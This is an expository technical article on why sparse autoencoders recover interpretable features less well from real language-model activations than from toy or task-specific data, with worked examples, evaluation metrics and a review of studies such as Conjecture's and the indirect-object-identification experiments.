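# Why sparse autoencoders do worse on real language-model activations than on toy or task-specific data, and which designs narrow the gap

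## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, to split each activation into a few parts that a person can interpret. When researchers build synthetic activations from known parts, an SAE can recover those parts almost exactly. It reconstructs less of each activation when the data comes from a language model processing general text, and the parts it finds are harder to trust.

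The question matters because SAEs are one of the main tools for examining what a model represents without relying on what it writes. If an auditor searches an incomplete set of SAE features for signs of deception and finds none, the auditor cannot tell whether the model has no such feature or the SAE missed it.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. Interpreting such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic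 citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers want to use features as the unit instead. A feature is a property that the data or the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script", but the term is hard to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They leaned towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admit this is slightly circular.

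SAEs rest on a claim about how features sit in the activation vector, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature corresponds to a fixed direction and that the directions of the active features add up to the activation. If feature *i* has direction *d_i* and is present with strength *c_i*, then

$$a \approx b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

where *b* is a constant offset. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, spell out the strong form of the hypothesis: a single large set of directions serves for all inputs, each activation uses only a few of them, and none of the strengths is negative. An SAE is a search for the *d_i* on the assumption that this strong form is roughly true.

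There are usually more features than entries in the vector. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

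The drawback is interference, the false signal that other active features add when one feature is read out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, therefore counts a stored feature as useful to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference. Sparsity makes reading it back possible. A vector of 512 numbers cannot in general determine the strengths of several thousand features, but it often can if only a handful of them are nonzero.

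### The standard design

An SAE has one hidden layer. From an activation vector *a* it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. Each latent has its own column of *W_dec*, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction *â*. The columns form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Many papers also call latents "features", although a given latent may not match anything the model represents.

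Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ. Researchers want a small number of active latents, but they penalize the sum instead because a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training. The decoder columns have to keep a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

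In a small worked example, the activation space has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, *b_dec* is zero, every entry of *b_enc* is −0.2, and λ is 0.4. The input is *a* = (2, 0), which is the first decoder direction at strength 2.

- The products of *a* with the three encoder directions are 2, 0 and −1.2.
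- The encoder bias lowers them to 1.8, −0.2 and −1.4, and ReLU leaves *f* = (1.8, 0, 0).
- The reconstruction is (1.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.04.
- The penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.76.

Latent activations of (2.6, 0.8, 1) also add up to exactly (2, 0), but their penalty is 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76, so training moves away from dense mixtures like this one. Latent activations of (2, 0, 0) are sparse and exact, yet their loss is 0.80, slightly worse than the 0.76 above. The L1 penalty therefore favours an answer that underestimates the true strength. This effect is called shrinkage, and several later designs are meant to remove it.

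The loss rewards good reconstruction from few latents. Researchers hope that this will also recover the true feature directions, but neither term of the loss measures that. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They chose this simple encoder over more powerful iterative methods partly because a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

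### Scores for reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active per activation vector; in the example above it is 1. Earlier work found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200, according to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs on language models. An L0 is only meaningful alongside a measure of fidelity, because an SAE can always lower its L0 by reconstructing activations less accurately, or reconstruct them more accurately by raising its L0.

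Explained variance is the usual fidelity measure. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

Loss recovered measures fidelity by its effect on the language model. The experimenter runs the model three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. If the prediction losses are *H_orig*, *H\** and *H_0*, the score is

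$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with the layer zeroed. The score is then (3.5 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.9. If zeroing the layer raised the loss only to 4.0, the same 0.5 increase from the reconstruction would give a score of 0.5, so the score depends heavily on how much the layer matters. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and one of 131,072 latents with a light penalty recovered 94.5%. They advise treating both figures with considerable caution. They expect a long tail of rare features, in which each further percentage point takes more latents to explain than the last.

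None of these scores shows that the latents are the right ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still give no insight into the model.

### Scores for the latents themselves

When the experimenter generates the data, the true feature directions are known, so feature recovery can be measured directly. Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) introduced mean max cosine similarity to do this. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score is the average, over all true features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity to any latent's direction. The maximum is necessary because an SAE learns its directions in no particular order. In the same toy experiments, an SAE with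 too small an L1 coefficient reached a low reconstruction error but still recovered the features poorly, so reconstruction error cannot replace this score.

A flaw of mean max cosine similarity is that it can count one latent as the best match for two features. For example, a latent that points halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which presents a large synthetic dataset for testing SAEs, uses one-to-one matching instead. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity in which no latent or feature appears twice, and the score is the average similarity of the pairs. This is stricter about merged features but more lenient about missing ones, because the average leaves out unmatched features when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features.

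A latent can also have the right direction but fire at the wrong times. The F1 score measures how well a latent detects a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A latent that fires 100 times, 80 of them correctly, for a feature that occurs 160 times has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62.

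On a language model, someone has to supply the labels for F1, and these describe human concepts that may or may not be the model's features. Bricken and colleagues similarly tested a latent against a human concept, Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% at the latent's weakest activations to 98% at its strongest.

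Automated interpretability scoring does not need such labels. A language model is given passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. A model then uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Cunningham and colleagues scored the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the scores in their examples vary widely: 0.55 for a latent described as the letter W and words that begin with it, 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references", and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". SAEBench instead scores the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. The choice of passages also affects what the score measures. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation strengths, because a test on the strongest examples and random text mostly checks whether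 the description separates large activations from zero.

The score also varies from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model five times with different random seeds. By his calculation, the automated interpretability scores from two single runs have to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

The scores divide as follows.

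| Score | Toy data | Language-model activations |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | yes | yes |
| Explained variance | yes | yes |
| Loss recovered | no, since no model predicts anything from the data | yes |
| Mean max cosine similarity and one-to-one matching, against true features | yes | no |
| F1 of a latent | against true features | only against human labels |
| Automated interpretability | no, since there is no text to describe | yes |

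Only L0 and explained variance can be measured on both toy data and language-model activations, and they are the scores that reveal least about whether the latents are right. Explained variance also means something different in each setting, because the experimenter decides how much of the variance in toy data comes from features, while nobody knows that share in a language model. The claim that SAEs do worse on real data therefore has to be inferred from several scores, some of which exist in only one setting, rather than from a drop in a single score. Good scores also deserve suspicion, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar SAE quality scores for trained models and for models with random weights.

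### Three comparisons

Discussions of the gap often run together three comparisons that differ in what they hold fixed.

Real activations differ from toy data in nearly every way at once, including the number of features, how often they occur together, whether fixed directions describe them at all, and whether the dictionary is wide enough to hold them. So a drop in quality from toy data to real activations is consistent with almost any explanation.

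A task SAE learns from a language model's activations on one task or domain, and a broad SAE learns from its activations on general text. Both use real activations, so comparing them changes only the training text. Makelov and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 Small for a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". To change which name the model had stored, they had to alter fewer latents in the task SAEs than in the broad ones. Both kinds used the same language model, so a general failure of the linear representation hypothesis cannot by itself explain the difference.

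SAEs can also be compared with directions learned from labeled data. Makelov and colleagues computed a dictionary from the known names and their positions in each sentence, and it gave better control over the model than either kind of SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the comparison on 113 classification datasets. They trained some classifiers on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on selected SAE latents, then kept whichever did best on validation data for each dataset. When data was plentiful and balanced, they kept the SAE version for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than it was without SAEs as an option. If a linear classifier succeeds on the raw activations but no small set of latents does, the activations contained the information in linear form and the SAE failed to isolate it.

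SAEs can do worse than classifiers trained with labels even on synthetic data, so a shortfall on real activations does not show that the activations are the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the two on synthetic data in which every feature is a fixed direction by construction. The classifiers reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. This mismatch was deliberate, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well.

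## The gap as measured on invented data, one task and general text

### Toy data and a six-layer language model

In 2022 Conjecture trained the same kind of SAE on toy data and on a language model's activations, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the toy-to-real gap directly. The toy data had 512 features, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about five of these directions, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. Features differed in how often they were active, and their chances of being active were correlated.

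The SAEs recovered the 512 directions almost completely over a wide range of settings. With 512 latents, any L1 coefficient between about 0.03 and 0.3 worked. Dictionaries up to eight times that width also worked, although wider ones needed a larger coefficient. At least part of the reason was that the researchers had divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so doubling the width halved the penalty on the same activations. Lee Sharkey, one of the report's authors, later regretted this choice. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication with public code, reproduced the toy result and mentions two further replications.

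For the language model, the researchers needed signs of success that do not depend on knowing the true directions. They found three that worked on toy data:

- Latents that never activate, known as dead latents, hardly occurred until the dictionary had more latents than there were features or the penalty became too strong. The point where they began to appear marked the right width.
- As the L1 coefficient rose, both terms of the loss stayed roughly level for a while. Then the reconstruction error jumped and the penalty term fell to zero. Recovery was high where both terms were level.
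- Two dictionaries that have both found the true directions must agree with each other, while two that have failed can fail in different ways. The researchers compared each dictionary with the wider ones by mean max cosine similarity, and agreement peaked near the right width and penalty.

They then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, using 1,024-dimensional activations from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The signs no longer looked the same. In the second layer, which was roughly typical, even a dictionary of 102,400 latents had no dead ones. The loss had a flat region but no clear peak to mark the right setting. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so SAEs of different widths often learned quite different directions.

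Taken literally, the absence of dead latents implied over 100,000 features in a model that passes vectors of 256 numbers between layers. Conjecture heavily caveated that figure, and Sharkey later regretted giving it because many readers gave it too much weight.

The report lists seven possible reasons for the mismatch. Even the widest SAE may have been too narrow, or training may have stopped before the directions settled. In the language model, a feature might be spread over a range of directions instead of having a single one, and background noise in the activations might make features harder to learn. The other three reasons are shortcomings of the toy data. Its directions could have negative entries, whereas MLP activations are usually positive. It had only two features per dimension, and its correlations and frequencies may have been wrong.

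One reader of the report also pointed out that all the toy features drew their strengths from the same range, though there is no particular reason to expect this in a real network. Others suspected that the toy features, at two per dimension, interfere with each other less than features in a language model do. One of the authors agreed that this probably explains much of the mismatch.

Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. This is plausible because Conjecture collected only about 15 million activation vectors, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion a year later on a layer half as wide.

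Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison in early 2023 on a far smaller language model, whose MLP activations had only 64 dimensions (slides, *Minor sparse coding update*). The plots for toy data and the language model now looked much more similar, according to their accompanying post, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*. They very tentatively put the number of features in the layer at between 512 and 1,024, and estimated that about 600 were easy to label. One latent, for example, fired on the full stop after "Mr". Another replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, confirmed the core results on models of about the same size.

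This follow-up cannot show which suspicion was right, because a tiny model both has fewer features to find and is easier to train an SAE on. It does make the toy data's two features per dimension a less convincing explanation. If the estimate is right, the tiny model's layer held 8 to 16 features per dimension, and the plots still resembled the toy ones. However, the estimate relies on the same kind of plots, so it is weak evidence.

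Two larger studies followed in 2023, one by Bricken and colleagues on their one-layer model and one by Cunningham and colleagues on Pythia models. Both found that SAE latents were easier to interpret than individual neurons, but that does not show that SAEs recover true features from a language model as they do from toy data.

### A task with known attributes

Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand for a task that researchers already understood in detail, then used it in place of the true features as the standard for judging SAEs.

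The task, called indirect object identification, is the one in which GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the book. The right answer is "Mary", since John is the giver. Three attributes describe each prompt:

- IO, the indirect object, which is the name to predict (Mary)
- S, the subject, which is the repeated name (John)
- Pos, the position, which records whether the IO name comes first or second

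Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. They found 26 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, which together account for most of the model's performance on the task. Some heads detect which name is repeated and where. Others send a signal that reduces attention to that name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged about 3.3 on the test prompts.

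To build the labeled dictionary, Makelov and colleagues took averages. The direction for "the IO name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts in which that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{IO=Mary} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid IO = Mary] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The reconstruction of any activation is then the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute:

$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{Pos}$$

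Each direction in the labeled dictionary always appears at the same strength, while an SAE can vary the strength of every latent from prompt to prompt. So if the labeled dictionary still does better, a good sparse dictionary existed for the task and SAE training failed to find it.

The choice of IO, S and Pos as attributes could have been arbitrary, so the researchers tried others. When they described each prompt by its first, second and third name, the reconstructions were poor. When they gave each name separate directions for the two positions, the results were nearly the same as with the original attributes. This suggests that the original attributes are at least close to what the model uses.

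The task SAEs used prompts from the task as training text, and the broad SAEs used OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Both kinds had the standard ReLU design with an L1 penalty and covered the places in the model where the 26 heads read and write information. The table shows other differences between them.

| | Task SAEs | Broad SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 task prompts | 250 million activation vectors from OpenWebText |
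| Latents per SAE | 1,024 | 8,192, of which 20% to 90% were dead |
| Choice of L1 coefficient | four values tried at every location | one starting value, changed where the scores looked bad |
| L0, for most SAEs | below 25 on the task | 2 to 12 on OpenWebText |
| Fidelity, for most SAEs | over 0.8 of the logit difference recovered | 0.4 to 0.9 of the loss recovered |

The fidelity scores use mean ablation as their baseline, which replaces each activation with its average over the data. This is stricter than setting activations to zero. On the task prompts, it removes information about the names and their positions but keeps what all the prompts share, such as their grammar.

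The researchers then ran four tests on the dictionaries. In the sufficiency test, they replaced activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They did this for a whole group of heads at once because that has a stronger effect than changing one head.

The necessity test does the reverse. It removes the reconstruction and leaves the average activation plus whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant to the task, the model should do as badly as it does under mean ablation. The score is

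$$1 - \frac{|LD_{mean} - LD_{removed}|}{|LD_{mean} - LD_{clean}|}$$

where *LD* is the logit difference under mean ablation, after removal of the reconstruction, and with no intervention. Suppose these are 0.3, 0.9 and 3.3. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, because the leftover part still helped the model a little.

In the sparse editing test, the researchers tried to change one attribute, such as a name from "Mary" to "Mike", by removing a few latents from the activation and adding a few from the target activation, which came from the altered prompt. An algorithm picked latents one by one to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the target. An edit succeeded if the model then made the same prediction as when the researchers inserted the whole target activation. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit that removes all of it can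 also change the name.

This test assumes nothing about what the latents mean. It even allows a different set of latents for every prompt, so it does not penalize an SAE for dividing up the names in an unexpected way.

The interpretability test does assess what latents mean. For each latent, the researchers searched for the description with the highest F1 score, from candidates that included single names, names in a particular position, groups of names, and the gender usually associated with a name. They then checked whether the model relied on the latents with good descriptions.

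### Results for the three kinds of dictionary

The labeled dictionary did well on every test, though it passes the F1 test by construction. It could change an attribute by swapping one direction for another. The model's prediction matched the target edit more than 80% of the time, except for edits to S, where the test had little room to show a difference.

Task SAEs did clearly, though not catastrophically, worse on sufficiency and necessity, and broad SAEs did notably worse still. Later papers quote performance drops of 10% and 40% for this comparison, but Makelov and colleagues state neither figure. They present the results in a bar chart with separate bars for six groups of activations, and any single percentage hides how much the results differ between groups.

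The two kinds of SAE differed more in editing tests. Changing two to six latents in task SAEs could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO. Broad SAEs often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and sometimes even 32 weren't enough. Many of these edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction, so they were closer to replacing the activation than to editing it. Results for S were mostly inconclusive because the model's prediction usually matched the target edit without any intervention.

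As a control, the researchers trained some task SAEs with the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, so that only the rest of the SAE could learn. These did much worse at editing than ordinary task SAEs, and about as well as the broad SAEs. For editing on this task, then, directions learned from general text were no more useful than random directions with an encoder trained on the task.

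The results for interpretability were different. Only some of the broad SAEs' latents fired on the task prompts, but many of those had descriptions with high F1 scores. These latents were of similar kinds to those in the task SAEs, and were consistent with what Wang and colleagues had found about the heads. For example, there were latents for particular IO names in the outputs of name-mover heads. One latent that fired for IO names beginning with "E" also fired on ordinary web text, just before words beginning with "E".

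A broad SAE can contain latents with sensible descriptions and still give little control. Makelov and colleagues suspect that both kinds of SAE had learned something like small, overlapping groups of names, which may explain this. If "Mary" is the sum of several latents, each shared with a few other names, every latent has a reasonable description, but changing "Mary" to "Mike" means replacing several of them.

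In the task SAEs, keeping only latents whose descriptions had an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. For editing, choosing latents by their descriptions worked not much worse than choosing them by distance to the target. In broad SAEs, edits guided by descriptions still required many latents.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues examined one name-mover head to see where the task SAEs went wrong. The head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens it attends to, contains both the IO name and the S name. Removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the task SAEs found latents for almost every IO name and very few S names.

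Poor tuning was the most obvious possible cause, so the researchers pushed every setting well beyond its usual range. They used up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 training prompts and 6,000 passes through the data, and they varied the L1 coefficient a hundredfold. The dataset contains 216 names, but no run produced latents with an F1 above 0.5 for more than 22 S names.

The labeled directions for IO names were slightly longer than those for S names. To test whether this mattered, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the IO direction from each activation and trained new SAEs. As the IO signal shrank, the SAEs found fewer IO names and more S names. They call this feature occlusion, where a stronger feature hides a weaker one even when the difference in strength is small.

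A toy model reproduced this difference. Each synthetic activation was the sum of two random directions, one from a set scaled to the average length of the IO directions and one from a set scaled to that of the S directions. When a match required an F1 of at least 0.9, the SAEs easily found a latent for each of the longer directions but had more trouble with the shorter ones. Lowering the threshold shrank the difference and eventually eliminated it, so the SAEs often did have latents for the shorter directions, but these matched them less closely.

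The standard loss gives some reason to expect a preference for stronger features. If a feature has strength *c* and no other latent covers it, the best latent activation is *c* − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (*c* − λ/2)². With λ = 0.4, the loss falls by 0.64 for a feature of strength 1 and by 1.00 for one of strength 1.2, so a 20% stronger feature gives a 56% larger reduction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the labeled dictionary has only about 500 directions and an SAE with 8,192 latents has ample room for both sets of names.

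The same head also showed the opposite problem, which Makelov and colleagues call over-splitting. Pos has only two values, so one or two latents should be enough for it, but the task SAEs learned ten or more. Each was active on a small subset of the prompts with one Pos value. The subsets barely overlapped and had no apparent meaning.

Overfitting is at most part of the cause of this pattern. An SAE could produce it by memorizing accidental groupings in its training data, but SAEs trained from different random starts or on different prompts learned Pos latents that were more alike than expected by chance.

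A second toy model suggests that the loss itself favors splitting. The data form two round clouds in 100 dimensions, centered at +μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. A person would describe them with two latents, one for each cloud, and an SAE with only two latents does learn that solution for suitable L1 coefficients. The researchers compared it with an untrained SAE whose 1,000 latent directions they drew at random from the data distribution. The random SAE had the lower loss at every L1 coefficient they tried. They estimated the loss over the whole distribution rather than a particular training set, so more training data would not remove this advantage. Wide SAEs trained on the same data also ended up with many active latents.

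The geometry of the clouds makes this less surprising. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 4 comes from the position of the cloud's center and 100 from random scatter. Two latents pointing along +μ and −μ can account for at most about 5% of the variance. Many latents pointing in scattered directions can reconstruct some of the rest, which lowers the loss even though the scatter is meaningless.

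These two toy models relate to two possible causes of the gap that came out of Conjecture's experiments. Conjecture's toy data had no noise, and all its features had the same range of strengths. Makelov and colleagues changed the strengths in one toy model and added noise in the other, and in each case SAEs stopped finding the intended features cleanly. Real activations probably differ from Conjecture's data in both ways, but the toy models don't show how much of the gap these differences cause. Over-splitting may also not always be a mistake, because the model may not represent Pos as one two-valued property, even though it looks like one to a person.

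### How fair the comparison was

The labeled dictionary is a demanding standard because people chose its attributes and the tests involve changing exactly those attributes. Makelov and colleagues describe an equally legitimate dictionary that might use one strong direction for the usual gender of a name and a weak one for the particular name. Changing a name would then take up to two swaps instead of one, and none of the name directions would need to resemble a labeled one. The editing test partly allows for this, since its result doesn't depend on what the latents mean, but it still counts how many latents an edit needs. The F1 test depends on human categories throughout.

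A more serious problem, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledged, was that they had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly. In a follow-up within months, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) called their first way of selecting SAEs unfair to the method. They used better training procedures and chose the L1 coefficient and stopping point that brought edited activations closest to the target. Task SAEs could then nearly match the labeled dictionary while exchanging only two latents.

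Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, came much closer to the labeled dictionary than standard SAEs did. Top-k SAEs, which drop the L1 penalty and keep a fixed number of latents active, did even better in most cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) reports the same ordering. Before publishing their original study at ICLR in 2025, Makelov and colleagues revised its conclusion to say that gated and top-k SAEs were competitive with the labeled dictionary.

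Choosing SAEs by how close their edits come to the target is nearly the same as choosing them by their test results, so the results call for some caution. This is less of a problem for the top-k figures, because the researchers fixed the number of active latents at three, one per attribute, and used only SAEs from the end of training.

Gated SAEs edited more successfully than standard ones even though their latents were somewhat less similar to the labeled directions, so the better SAEs had not simply rediscovered those directions. Similarity was high for IO but not for Pos, which the SAEs had probably split again. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* also found that a low L0 was a better predictor of good edits than the share of the logit difference recovered. Anyone who selects SAEs mainly for faithful reconstruction may therefore choose the wrong ones for editing.

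These improvements, all to task SAEs, show that much of the original shortfall against the labeled dictionary came from tuning and design, but they don't address the difference between task and broad SAEs. That difference is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in more than their training text. The broad SAEs had a different width and many dead latents, and the researchers searched much less for good settings because each one took more compute to train. They also chose the task SAEs partly by their logit difference on the task itself, but tuned the broad ones by scores on general text.

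Tuning probably does not explain the whole gap, because edits made with the broad SAEs worked no better than edits along random directions. A broad SAE has to divide its latents among everything on the web, and sentences about two people and a gift are a tiny part of that. Still, results from one task on one small model cannot separate the effect of the training text from the effect of tuning. Later researchers returned to the question with medical text.

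## How crowded the activation space is

One suspected cause of the gap is that a language model packs its features more tightly than toy data does. The term "superposition density" conflates two quantities, the number of features the model can use per dimension and the number active at once in a single activation vector. Active features interfere with one another, and the more features the model has in total, the more chances an SAE has to mistake that interference for a feature.

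### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. An encoder estimates each feature's value by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applying ReLU.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the true feature strengths. Elhage and colleagues describe interference as a drawback of superposition that requires nonlinear filtering, which ReLU provides here.

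If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. The three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0). Both cases have 1.5 features per dimension and differ only in how many features are active.

### Interference from many features

With many features, the reading of feature *j* is

$$a \cdot d_j = c_j + \sum_{i \neq j} c_i \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

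where the sum is the interference. Its typical size is easy to work out if the directions are random:

- The squared components of a unit vector along *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction favors none of the axes, so the squared dot product of two random directions averages 1/*d*. A typical dot product is therefore about 1/√*d*, and it can have either sign.
- If *k* features are active at strength 1, they contribute about *k* such terms. Because the signs are random, the terms partly cancel and their variances add. The total variance is *k*/*d*, so the typical interference is √(*k*/*d*).

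GPT-2 Small passes vectors of 768 numbers between its layers. With 34 features active, the typical interference is √(34/768), or 0.21, on a reading that should be 0 or 1. In a toy space of 100 dimensions with only 20 features active, it is 0.45, more than twice as high.

This rule does not include the total number of features, but each inactive feature adds another chance of a false reading. Suppose a latent fires whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, and the interference follows a normal distribution. At a typical interference of 0.21, about 0.9% of the inactive features would exceed that threshold. A model with 1,000 features would produce about 8 false firings alongside its 34 real ones, and a model with 100,000 features about 870. At a typical interference of 0.45, 13% would exceed the threshold, so even 1,000 features would produce about 130 false firings.

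A trained encoder can do somewhat better because it can read a feature along a different direction from the one the decoder writes. A language model's directions also aren't random. The rule is a baseline for comparing datasets, such as Conjecture's toy data and the later synthetic data in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

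| Data | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Features per dimension | √(*k*/*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, toy data | 256 | 512 | 5 | 2 | 0.14 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, small test | 8 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large test | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, one setting | 47 | 100 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 768 | unknown | 36, by one SAE's L0 | unknown | 0.22 |

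Three of these datasets have about two features per dimension, yet their interference ranges from 0.14 to 0.61.

This matters for an objection that Charlie Steiner and other readers raised in 2022, that Conjecture's toy data was too easy because it had only two features per dimension. Some expected features at that ratio to form mostly opposite pairs, which hardly interfere once ReLU removes the negative readings. Sharkey admitted that he had not considered strongly interfering superposition. Proponents of the argument about opposite pairs soon noticed that it was partly mistaken, because Conjecture had drawn the feature directions at random instead of letting a network arrange them.

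The toy data was uncrowded mainly because only five features were active in 256 dimensions. Adding thousands more features while keeping five active would have created many more chances for false firings without making any single reading noisier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later varied crowding directly in SynthSAEBench.

### When recovery is possible

Interference distorts simple readings, but the correct feature strengths may still be recoverable from the activation. In the plane, the activation for features 1 and 2 together gave readings of 0.5 and 0.5. Someone who knows that only those two are active can solve two equations, *c*₁ − 0.5*c*₂ = 0.5 and *c*₂ − 0.5*c*₁ = 0.5, and get the right strengths of 1 and 1. One can also work out which two are active, because every point in the plane lies between exactly one pair of neighboring directions.

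Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives the general condition. If at most *k* of *n* features are active, and their directions are known and suitably spread out, an algorithm can recover the exact strengths from a vector of *d* numbers when

$$d \geq C\, k \ln(n/k)$$

for some constant *C*. The number of dimensions has to grow almost in proportion to the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total. "Suitably spread out" means that no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activation, or nearly the same one. Random directions satisfy this with high probability.

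In synthetic tests with 50 to 200 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery began to work at a *C* of about 2. If that value also holds at larger sizes, 768 dimensions with 34 active features could support a total of about 2.7 million features, while 100 dimensions with 20 active features could support only about 240.

Linear recovery of features needs far more dimensions than nonlinear recovery. For a million features with *k* = 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has a hidden size of 4,096, between the two. Both estimates set the unknown constants to 1. Using the *C* they measured would double the first, but the gap would remain large. The linear bound grows roughly with *k*² because a linear reading has to work for every combination of features. In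 the worst combinations, all the interference has the same sign, so it grows with *k* instead of √*k*.

A model can therefore add a fixed direction for a feature even if a dot product can't read that feature accurately. Such a feature is linearly represented but not linearly accessible. The linear representation hypothesis only claims that features are linearly represented.

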